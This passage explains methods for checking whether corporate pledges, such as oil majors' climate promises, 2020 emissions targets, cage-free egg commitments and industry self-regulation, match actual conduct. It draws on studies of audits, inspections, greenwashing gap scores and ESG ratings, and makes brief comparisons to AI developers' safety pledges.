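The companies' language changed more than their pledges or actions. Shell's mentions of "low-carbon energy" rose from 59 to 503, and BP's use of words related to climate change rose from 22 to 326, but Chevron's language barely changed. ExxonMobil's figures are unreliable because it published only short summary reports in every year except 2020, and a few keywords make up a larger share of a short text. Scores for pledges also rose, particularly at the two European companies, BP and Shell, after 2016, while scores for actions lagged. The gap between pledges and actions was widest at BP, which had the highest score for pledges. In 2019, BP promised to shift investment away from oil and gas but added 58,000 square kilometres to the area where it could explore for them.

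The gap between words and conduct may be wider than these scores suggest. Five of the 11 action indicators measure whether the company has formulated a strategy, for example for cutting emissions or moving staff to low-carbon work. A written strategy is better than a slogan, but having one doesn't show that the company has acted on it. Another indicator counts joining an industry climate group as action. Only a few require a change in operations, such as cutting fossil fuel production because of the climate.

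The spending figures are the weakest part of the study, because none of the companies consistently published its annual spending on clean energy. Li and colleagues instead used an outside estimate for the whole period from 2010 to the third quarter of 2018. By that estimate, clean energy made up a little over 2 percent of capital spending at BP, 1.33 percent at Shell and less than 0.25 percent at each of the American companies. Because the estimate is a single total, it doesn't show whether spending was rising. It also ends before BP and Shell announced their net zero goals in 2019 and 2020, so it can't show whether they kept those promises.

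One of Shell's promises was precise enough to check. The company said it would invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewable energy from 2018 to 2020. It spent $0.9 billion in 2020. Li and colleagues describe this as less than half of what Shell pledged, which is true of the top of the range, but it was only 10 percent below the bottom. The more serious problem is that Shell published no spending figures for 2018 or 2019.

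A company's conduct can also change without a pledge. ExxonMobil's oil and gas production fell from the equivalent of about 4.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to under 3.8 million in 2020, although the company rejected the idea that producers should cut output for the climate. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to market conditions, but a researcher who looked only at production would rank ExxonMobil as the most committed of the four companies.

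Later evidence mostly supports their conclusion that the companies were not making the transition. In *Oil and gas industry's marginal share of global renewable energy*, Llavero-Pasquina and Bontempi (2025) calculated how much renewable capacity the industry owns. According to an advocacy group's summary, the Center for Climate Integrity's *Big Oil is not a partner in the energy transition*, the 250 largest oil and gas companies had 1.42 percent of the world's total and had acquired more than half of that by buying existing operations. An oil company that buys a working wind farm increases its own clean energy figures without adding to the world's supply. The Lens reported in *Study: Oil companies are not 'part of the solution'* that renewable sources provided 0.35 percent of the primary energy Shell produced.

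Low-carbon spending has since fallen. Prokerala's *Oil majors reduce low-carbon spending to invest in hydrocarbons* (2026) cites a brokerage's estimate that seven large oil companies spent about $8.3 billion on low-carbon projects in 2025, down from about $24 billion in 2024. BP has also reduced the recorded value of what it had already bought. It wrote off $4 billion to $5 billion in January 2026 and expected to write off another $3 billion to $4.5 billion for the third quarter, according to trend.at's *BP-Milliarden-Abschreibungen im Ökostrom-Geschäft* (2026).

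A write-down of this kind is evidence that BP's green promises were more than talk, since a company cannot write off assets it never had. The write-downs are an imprecise measure of BP's green spending because they cover a division that also includes natural gas. But they suggest that BP's response was partly substantive for some years before the company reversed it. A comparison that ended in 2020 could not have shown this.

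### Climate targets that expired in 2020

A pledge with a deadline is simpler to test, because once the date has passed the company has either met it or not. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, applied this test to 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They used the companies' answers to an annual questionnaire from CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. To exclude minor pledges, they kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

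Jiang and colleagues found that 633 companies (61 percent) met their targets and 88 (9 percent) missed them. The other 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on their targets before the final result was due, without having met them. The researchers call these targets "disappeared". They excluded companies that had left the CDP survey, so these 320 were still answering the questionnaire but no longer mentioned the target.

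The disappeared targets make it difficult to state a success rate. The outcomes of some can be estimated because many of the companies still published their emissions. Among disappeared targets for total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output, 63.2 percent would have been missed. The table shows how the success rate changes with how these companies are counted. The last row assumes that the 63.2 percent applies to all 320.

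| Treatment of the 320 companies | Companies that met their target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 of 721 | 88 percent |
| Count them all as failures | 633 of 1,041 | 61 percent |
| Estimate their results from emissions | about 751 of 1,041 | 72 percent |

Leaving out the targets that disappeared is the worst choice because companies that expect to fail have the most reason to stop reporting. Companies whose targets disappeared had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. In the energy industry, only two companies reported a failure, but about 39 percent had a target that disappeared. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020.

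Even 61 percent may overstate the companies' success. They reported their own progress, although Jiang and colleagues confirmed that those claiming success had cut their emissions more than those admitting failure. A company with several targets also counted as successful if it met one and failed none, even if another had disappeared.

Companies had little reason to fear missing their targets. Of the 88 that missed them, only three received press coverage for it, and all three had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found that failure did not significantly affect share prices, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals. However, companies' environmental ratings and press coverage had improved when they first announced the targets. Unlike the incentive plans, the targets did not move share prices when announced, but in both cases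 companies benefited at adoption and faced little penalty afterwards.

Two of the companies that got press coverage, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, lost about 4 and 6 percent of their value relative to the market in the days around the articles. Two cases prove little, and other news may have affected the shares. If the articles were the cause, investors penalized companies that admitted failure but not those that quietly dropped their targets.

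Many more companies now have targets. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms disclosed one in 2025. To check the results in 2030, researchers will need to save the targets now, because some companies will have removed them by then.

### Cage-free egg pledges

Animal-welfare groups face the same problem with silent companies, but they have an advantage over climate researchers because they often won the pledges themselves and kept the original wording. Since the mid-2010s, their campaigns have led hundreds of restaurant chains, food manufacturers and supermarkets to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, often by 2025. Companies fulfil this promise by changing which eggs they buy, so the natural measure is the share of a company's eggs that come from cage-free farms.

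Outsiders cannot see those purchases, so EggTrack, a public tracker run by the charity Compassion in World Farming, relies on the percentages that companies publish. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal-welfare groups, also tracks pledges and presses companies to report on them. Before the large group of 2025 deadlines arrived, the alliance estimated that companies had fulfilled roughly nine in ten of the pledges that had fallen due. That rate is high for promises made under pressure, but it may not hold for later deadlines, because the companies that chose early dates were probably those that found the change easiest.

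A tracker's results also depend on how it counts companies that report nothing. Suppose 100 companies each have a pledge that has fallen due. Sixty report that they have finished, 10 report that they have not, and 30 do not answer. The fulfilment rate is 86 percent among companies that reported and 60 percent among all companies. A campaign group has reasons to prefer either figure, because it can use the higher one to show donors that campaigns work and the lower one to put pressure on companies that are late. It is safest to publish the number of companies that did not answer next to the rate.

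Government counts of cage-free hens provide a partial check on what companies report. If buyers claim to have switched to cage-free eggs but the number of cage-free hens has hardly grown, some of the claims must be false. Growth in that number does not prove the claims true, because several US states have banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, and flocks there would have changed without any pledges.

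### A pledge rewritten before it falls due

Some companies replace a pledge before they have met or missed it. The Finnish airline Finnair had an emissions target for 2020, but its financial statements that year did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set new targets to cut its emissions roughly in half by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

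Jiang and colleagues think that the 320 companies whose targets disappeared include some that quietly dropped a target they were going to miss and others that replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. On average, these companies cut their emissions about as much as those that met their targets. A researcher who counted every replaced target as a broken promise would be unfair to the companies that chose more ambitious ones, but one who accepted every replacement would allow any company to avoid failure by replacing a target it was going to miss.

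Comparing the headline figures is not enough to tell which kind of replacement it is. Suppose a company promised in 2015 to cut its emissions by 30 percent by 2025. By 2024 it has cut them by 12 percent, and it announces a new target of 50 percent by 2035. The new target is more ambitious, but if the company meets it through steady progress from 2024 onwards, it will have cut its emissions by only about 15 percent in 2025, half of what it first promised, and will not reach 30 percent until 2029, four years late.

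The researcher should therefore keep a dated copy of the original pledge, judge the company against it on the original target date, and score the new pledge separately. The company's progress at the time of the change also matters, because a company that was on schedule when it raised its target has a much better case than one that was far behind. A company that was behind may still have had a good reason, such as a new technology that did not work, and it deserves some credit for saying so openly, but its first pledge remains unfulfilled.

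Without the original text of a pledge, a researcher could miss that a company has moved away from it. In 2020, BP said that it would raise its yearly low-carbon spending to between $3 billion and $4 billion by 2025 and to $5 billion by 2030. Norman (2026), in *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*, reported that the company has since moved away from its green targets. Someone who compared BP's present spending only with its present plans might find that they match. AI developers have also rewritten safety pledges before the conditions in them were met, so their actions should be compared with the original wording too.

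## Emissions records, inspections and audits

Many of the records researchers use to test a pledge come from the company that made the pledge. The companies with emissions targets for 2020 reported their own progress, and the four oil companies decided how much of their clean energy spending to publish. Before relying on any operational record (data on what a company did), a researcher should ask who produced it, who paid for it and who can check it.

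The answers show how much the company controls the record. The table lists the main kinds of record, starting with those that companies control most.

| Record | Who produces it | Who pays | Who can check it | How the company can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | The company | The company | Often nobody | By choosing what to include |
| Self-report required by law | The company | The company | The regulator, and researchers if it is public | By misreporting, at some legal risk |
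| Paid audit | An auditor the company hires | The company | Anyone able to repeat the measurements | By hiring a lenient auditor |
| Government inspection | A public official | The public | Courts, and sometimes the public | By preparing for visits or lobbying the agency |
| Outside measurement | A public agency, university or campaign group | Usually the public or donors | Other people with instruments or access to the data | Mainly by disputing the method |

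An honest factory's own meter may give a better figure than a satellite, so independent records are not always more accurate. The type of instrument also doesn't determine whether a record is independent. Data from a monitor inside a chimney are still self-reported if the factory runs the monitor and decides which readings to publish.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's reputation suffered badly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In October 1989, its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme whose ten principles and six codes of practice every member had to adopt. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not say by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and no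 outsider had to verify it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which US factories have had to report their releases of hazardous chemicals since 1987. Because some chemicals are far more harmful than others and large factories release more than small ones, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a factory of a given size and line of business would normally release. They scored each factory on how far it was above or below that level, then averaged the scores for each company. The data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 belonged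 to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. This difference is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That test has little power because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during those years. The results give no sign that membership sped up improvement, but they do not firmly establish that it slowed improvement.

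King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. In their main analysis by company, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 and members' by about 2 points. In the equivalent analysis by factory, the increases were about 13 and 6 points. King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before, which fits the company figures better than the factory figures. Non-members' progress sped up more in both analyses, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

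Companies also report the inventory data themselves, so members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. The inventory is still a better test than the members' own assessments, because companies had to include the chemicals and factories specified by law. It covers only toxic releases, so members may have made more progress in areas it doesn't measure, such as preparing for emergencies.

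In 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that new management rules had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

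### Reported reductions and rising emissions

Companies have more control over what goes into a voluntary report. A 1992 law created a registry at the US Department of Energy where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Participation grew quickly. According to the environmental group NRDC, 100 electric power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects by 1999, while the whole industry's carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 20.3 percent since 1990.

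Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. The combined emissions of the utilities that reported reductions rose over time, while those of the utilities that did not report any fell. The industry's total emissions would not show this difference.

The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) describes an earlier version of the study. The utilities had to give another federal agency detailed data on the fuel they used, which the researchers could use to calculate emissions. Of 550 reports to the registry, 323, or 59 percent, came from utilities whose emissions had actually increased. The companies also supplied the fuel data, but the data had to cover the whole business and served a different purpose, so a utility could not leave out a dirty plant to make its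 climate record look better.

Lyon said that the companies were "taking advantage of lax and inconsistent reporting rules", not lying. A utility could report on a single project instead of the whole company. It could compare its emissions with those of any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical level. Suppose a utility makes one plant more efficient, which saves 200,000 tonnes of emissions a year, but growing demand adds 500,000 tonnes at its other plants. The utility can truthfully report a reduction of 200,000 tonnes even though its total emissions rose by 300,000.

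Participants' total emissions rose partly because they tended to be large utilities facing growing demand, while non-participants were smaller and were not growing rapidly. The rise therefore does not prove that participants made less effort than non-participants. Carbon intensity, a utility's emissions per unit of electricity, allows a fairer comparison. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity, so participants' reports were poor evidence of improvement.

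The reasons some utilities took part are less clear. In 2007, the researchers reported that participants were more likely to be in states with many environmental group members. The 2011 article instead found that pressure from environmental groups made participation less likely, perhaps because the groups saw the registry as greenwash.

In 2006, the Department of Energy revised its guidelines to require companies to report reductions across the whole business. It has since proposed to rescind the rules on reporting, certification and independent verification. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, supported the proposal in Lewis (2025), *Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*.

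### How a true record can mislead

A company can also cut its reported emissions by changing how it accounts for electricity. In many countries, the owner of a wind or solar farm receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour the farm generates and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The buyer may then claim to have used renewable power, although it takes the same electricity from the grid as before.

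Companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways, and EPRI's *GHG Accounting Markets and Offsets* covers both in its guidance for power companies. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the power the company has contracted for and counts electricity matched by renewable certificates as zero-emission. In the invented example below, a company's grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in both years.

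| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 100,000 MWh | 120,000 MWh |
| Certificates bought | None | 120,000 |
| Location-based emissions | 40,000 tonnes | 48,000 tonnes |
| Market-based emissions | 40,000 tonnes | 0 tonnes |

The company can report that it eliminated its electricity emissions in a year when it used 20 percent more electricity from an unchanged grid. An auditor could check every certificate and confirm the figure of zero, so independent verification would not solve the problem.

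Whether the purchase helped the climate depends on what would have happened without it. If the certificates came from wind farms that were already running profitably, the company probably changed only who could claim the power. If it signed a long contract that allowed a developer to finance a new wind farm, it may have reduced emissions on the grid. The market-based total is zero in either case. A researcher should therefore check the location-based figure, the amount of electricity used, and whether the company paid for new generation.

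Carbon offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made elsewhere, raise a similar problem. Kim and Li (2026) found that firms use more cheap, low-quality offsets if they lack climate-related governance or if their climate claims get little outside attention. A company can also lower its own total by selling a dirty plant, even if the new owner keeps running it and the emissions continue. Critics complain that the US power industry's reporting template has no standard for baseline years or for the emissions of plants that a utility has sold (E&E News, *‘Unrig the data.’ How utilities embellish carbon cuts*).

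The total also depends on whether a company that sells fuel counts the emissions from burning it. US law has required large emitters and fuel suppliers to report to separate parts of one federal programme. According to EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026), reported emissions from direct emitters fell to 2,580 million tonnes in 2023, while those attributed to suppliers rose to 4,650 million. An oil company could cut its refineries' emissions while selling more fuel, so its record would look better or worse depending on which figure a researcher chose.

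### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

Audits are supposed to make company figures more trustworthy, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news risks losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row.

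Prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost an auditor about 40,000 rupees. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them.

To find out how unreliable the auditors' readings were, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a few weeks of the audit. They called these visits back-checks. The pollutants included particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the normal system, the auditors' readings differed greatly from the back-checks.

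| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| Above the limit | 7 percent | 59 percent |

Readings that bunch just under a limit are a warning sign, but they can also occur when plants clean up just enough to comply, or when the government sets the limit at a level that most plants already meet. In either case the back-check readings would have bunched in the same place, and they did not. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure anything, even when the true figure would have pleased the client.

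Across all pollutants, 56 percent of the back-check readings were within the limits, and auditors reported another 29 percent as within the limits when they were not. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but did not know about the back-checks, so some of this gap could come from plants that emitted less on the day of the audit. That would not easily explain why so many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit.

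### What happened when the incentives changed

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
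- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

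False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Auditors' reports overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 under the new one. The improvement was incomplete, since 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at a plant under the old one, so the difference can't be due to more honest firms choosing to take part.

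The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus probably mattered, because auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when it began. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since auditors could have taken the money and continued to invent readings.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The survey included plants that had not submitted audits, which is important because around 30 percent of plants submitted none each year and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to submit one.

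The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also bad.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Pollution could fall without a clear rise in compliance because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, often without getting below the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A study that measured only legal compliance would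 have missed the improvement.

Accurate audits might do much less where a regulator rarely punishes anyone. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually have colluded. But in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor, and the same conflict of interest can arise when AI developers choose who tests their models.

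### Government inspections

Government inspectors do not depend on the companies they inspect for work, but inspections can fail in other ways. Gujarat's High Court introduced the audit system because inspections seemed to be failing. The regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and inspectors can see only what is happening on the day they visit.

Inspections in Gujarat had consequences. In the year before the experiment, the regulator inspected nearly 80 percent of the plants that later submitted audits. It cited about a quarter of them for violations and cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent.

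Researchers who use inspection records need to know how many visits each plant received. A plant with three violations in ten visits has more violations than a plant with one in two visits, but a lower violation rate. A plant that was never inspected will have no recorded violations. Inspectors may also visit plants they already suspect more often, so even the violation rate may not reflect a plant's ordinary behaviour.

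### Measurements from outside the company

Satellites and local sensors can measure pollution without the company's permission. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) describes a coalition's use of satellite images and other data to estimate emissions around the world. The paper compares emissions datasets partly by whether their makers have tested them against direct measurements. It also records which datasets incorporate self-reports, which it describes as often prone to error. An estimate that includes a company's own figures cannot serve as an independent test of them.

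Some estimates don't use self-reports. Researchers measure gases in the atmosphere and use a model of the winds to trace them back to where they came from. This method usually estimates emissions minus removals for a whole area, not for individual sources, so it may show that a region's emissions are higher than its companies report without showing which company is responsible.

*Community Odour Reports as a Forecastable Sensor of Fugitive Emissions* (2026) tested whether residents' complaints about smells could show how much gas was escaping into their neighbourhood. It compared a year of weekly reports with measured exposure to the gas. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the weeks in the same order, was 0.88 in one area and 0.71 in another.

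Residents' reports were a much less reliable measure of the amount of gas, because people's readiness to complain varied. In the worst month, the estimate was too low by a factor of 4.1 in the first area and too high by a factor of 4.9 in the second. Such reports could cast doubt on a company's claim that a particular week was free of leaks, but they could not show that its annual emissions figure was 20 percent too low.

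To check a company's annual total, a researcher would need a list of the sites it owned that year and an emissions estimate for each site, with its margin of error. Suppose a company reports 100,000 tonnes and the outside estimate is 130,000 tonnes, give or take 40,000. The company's figure is within the margin, so the estimate does not contradict it. If the margin were 10,000 tonnes, the company would need to explain the difference, but the researcher would first need to check whether both figures covered the same sites and gases.

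## What a gap between claim and conduct proves

A researcher who has measured a company's claims and found a record of its conduct can subtract one from the other. The result is a gap score. Claims and conduct come in different units, such as sentences and tonnes, so the researcher first standardises each measure by working out how many standard deviations the company is above or below the average of a comparison group:

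gap score = standardised claims − standardised conduct

A positive score means the company stands higher on claims than on conduct, and a negative score means the reverse. Yu, Luu and Chen (2020) calculated such scores for 1,925 large companies in 47 countries in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures*. Their version is the most widely used. In *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger (2025) found it in 30 of the 111 studies they reviewed.

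### Companies that say little and do little

Suppose companies in an industry average 20 climate claims in their annual reports, with a standard deviation of 5. Over three years they cut emissions by an average of 6 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The table shows the scores of three invented companies.

| Company | Claims | Standardised claims | Emissions cut | Standardised conduct | Gap score |
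|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30 | +2 | 3 percent | −1 | +3 |
| Birch | 25 | +1 | 9 percent | +1 | 0 |
| Cedar | 10 | −2 | None | −2 | 0 |

Alder's high score is a reasonable warning. But Birch and Cedar have the same score, although Birch cut its emissions by more than the average and Cedar did nothing. Cedar has no gap because it claimed so little. Alder could also reduce its score to zero by deleting 15 claims, without cutting its emissions any further.

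Researchers can avoid this mistake by publishing both parts of the score. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) describes a typology in which Birch would be "vocal green" and Cedar "silent brown". Studies also differ in how they treat companies that disclose nothing. Yu and colleagues leave them out, while Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki give them the lowest mark for disclosure, which lowers these companies' gap scores.

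A gap score of zero doesn't mean that a company's claims are accurate. Standardising the scores for claims and conduct makes the average gap in the comparison group zero, even if every company exaggerates. Mirova's *Controversies ESG integration* summarises research in which companies' apparent environmental performance rose by roughly 40 percent from 2015 to 2023 while their real performance stayed flat. If a researcher standardised those scores separately for each year, the average gap would be zero in both 2015 and 2023.

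### From a gap to a symbolic response

Alder's score alone doesn't show that its response was symbolic. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The company's claim implies a certain practice.
2. The record measures that practice.
3. The record shows that the practice is absent.
4. No innocent explanation remains, such as delay, failed effort or secrecy.

If all four are true, the company has changed what it says without a matching change in what it does. They don't establish whether pressure caused it to change what it says.

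Many claims don't imply any particular practice. The disclosure score that Yu and colleagues use counts every figure a company publishes, whether flattering or not. A steelmaker that published a full and damning account of its pollution would score high on disclosure and low on performance, and so look like a greenwasher despite being candid. Researchers can limit the test to claims that are specific enough to be false, such as a target with a number and a date. This makes the inference safer, but companies that make only vague claims escape the test.

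### True figures that mislead

A company can also mislead people without saying anything false, by publishing accurate figures about its minor harms and leaving out the major ones. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this with data from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental damage:

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of environmental harm those indicators cover

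In their example, a railway company emits 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81 percent. Those 22 cause only 51 percent of its environmental damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. Every figure may be correct, but the company looks more open than it is. The measure therefore tests the implied claim that the published figures give a fair picture of the whole.

Among 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, those that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed, particularly in countries where companies faced more scrutiny. Marquis and colleagues had expected this, because critics watch the worst polluters most closely and being caught disclosing selectively would hurt their reputations. The finding is a reason not to assume that more damaging companies always disclose more selectively.

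Like the gap score, the measure doesn't separate silent companies from open ones, since a company that discloses nothing scores zero, as does one that discloses everything. When Marquis and colleagues left out the companies that disclosed nothing, their results hardly changed. Lublóy and colleagues raise a more serious objection. If a company halved all of its pollution and kept reporting the same indicators, its score would stay the same. Selective disclosure is therefore evidence about a company's openness, but a researcher still needs a record of the company's conduct to tell whether its response was symbolic.

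### Conduct scores that depend on the rater

Many researchers measure conduct with commercial ESG ratings, which differ widely between agencies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. A company in one agency's top tenth could be below average in another's ratings.

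Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out where the disagreement came from. Differences in how agencies measured the same thing accounted for 56 percent of it. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover, for example, and another by the number of court cases. Differences in what the agencies covered accounted for 38 percent, and differences in how they weighted the categories for only 6 percent. The correlation between agencies' scores was just 0.59 even on whether a company had separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair, which anyone can look up. On lobbying, companies that scored well with one agency tended to score badly with another.

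The choice of rating can change a study's main finding. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki compared the climate disclosure of 200 large European companies with their emissions per unit of revenue in 2023. When they used grades from CDP to measure disclosure, members of leading stock indices had gap scores 0.78 higher than other companies, after adjusting for other factors. When they replaced the CDP grades with environmental scores from the data company LSEG, keeping the same companies and emissions data, the difference fell to 0.02.

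One team used the LSEG score to measure claims, but Yu and colleagues had used its predecessor, the Asset4 rating, to measure conduct. Mirova reports that LSEG's ESG scores have a correlation of 0.57 with what companies claim about their environmental efforts and −0.26 with what they do. If that is right, a gap score that uses these ratings for conduct mostly subtracts one measure of claims from another.

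The best reply is to replace the rating with a direct record of the practice the company claimed, such as tonnes emitted or shares bought. Direct records can mislead too. An oil company's emissions per unit of revenue fall when the oil price rises, even if it burns as much fuel as before. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki's most reliable result is that companies using more renewable energy had smaller gaps, whichever disclosure score was used. But renewable electricity can also lower a company's reported emissions, which are part of the gap score, so some of that relationship may come from how the score is calculated.

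### Missing evidence and innocent explanations

A low conduct score doesn't show that a practice is absent. Alder was below average but still cut its emissions by 3 percent, which may be all it had promised. A practice may also be missing from a record because the record doesn't cover it.

The absence of a practice from the record is strong evidence that it didn't exist only if the record would otherwise have included it. The proxy statements that Westphal and Zajac searched for grants to chief executives nearly meet this condition, but a voluntary sustainability report does not, because the company chooses what to include. Lublóy and colleagues describe a study that compared company reports with government records of environmental penalties and counted a company as greenwashing if its reports omitted a penalty. This test is convincing but narrow, because companies in countries with strict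 disclosure rules and a free press typically disclose all their penalties.

Even when a practice is clearly absent, there may be an innocent explanation. A new furnace takes years to build, and it may not work when it is finished. An AI developer may keep a safety measure secret because the details would help attackers. Critics can always suggest another such explanation, so a researcher cannot rule them all out.

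However, these explanations predict different evidence. If a project is late, there should be orders, permits and contracts, and the gap should start to close by a date the company can give in advance. If an effort failed, there should be spending and staff, and the response was substantive despite the poor result. If a company is keeping its work secret, it can show the work to an auditor who agrees to confidentiality. A company that can produce none of this evidence when asked has a much weaker case. A single-year study, like Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki's, cannot show whether a gap later closes.

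Lublóy and colleagues found that only nine of the 111 greenwashing studies they reviewed examined actual incidents, while the rest identified companies that might be greenwashing. Even the number of incidents depends on how they are counted. The EU's securities regulator found 257 greenwashing controversies when it searched a commercial database for the word "greenwashing", and 630 when its experts read the descriptions.

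### How much an indicator should change the verdict

Because researchers can rarely establish all four premises, they also need a way to weigh incomplete evidence. An indicator is an observable quantity used as evidence of something that nobody can observe directly. It helps to separate substantive from symbolic responses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Bayes' rule shows by how much it should change a researcher's view:

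odds after = odds before × (probability of the indicator if the response is substantive / probability if it is symbolic)

The odds are the probability that the response is substantive divided by the probability that it is symbolic. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the indicator is useless because it leaves the odds unchanged.

The table compares a cheap indicator, such as a published policy, with a costly one, such as a large budget that an outside auditor has confirmed. All the numbers are invented. The researcher initially assumes that substantive and symbolic responses are equally likely.

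| | Cheap indicator | Costly indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a substantive response that have it | 90 percent | 60 percent |
| Companies with a symbolic response that have it | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| Likelihood ratio when it is present | 1.5 | 6 |
| Probability of a substantive response if it is present | 60 percent | 86 percent |
| Probability of a substantive response if it is absent | 20 percent | 31 percent |

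Meeting the harder indicator is much better evidence of a substantive response, although fewer of the companies that really change meet it. But the easier indicator, a published policy, is more informative when it is missing, because nearly every company that is changing its conduct will have one.

The starting odds matter too. If the researcher initially thinks that a quarter of responses are substantive, the costly indicator raises the probability that a response is substantive to 67 percent, while the cheap one raises it to 33 percent.

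Cheap indicators usually aren't independent among companies of the same type, because a company that publishes a policy to improve its image will probably also form a committee and sign a public pledge. Counting each of these separately would exaggerate the evidence. Five indicators with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 7.6, more than the costly one, only if they were independent.

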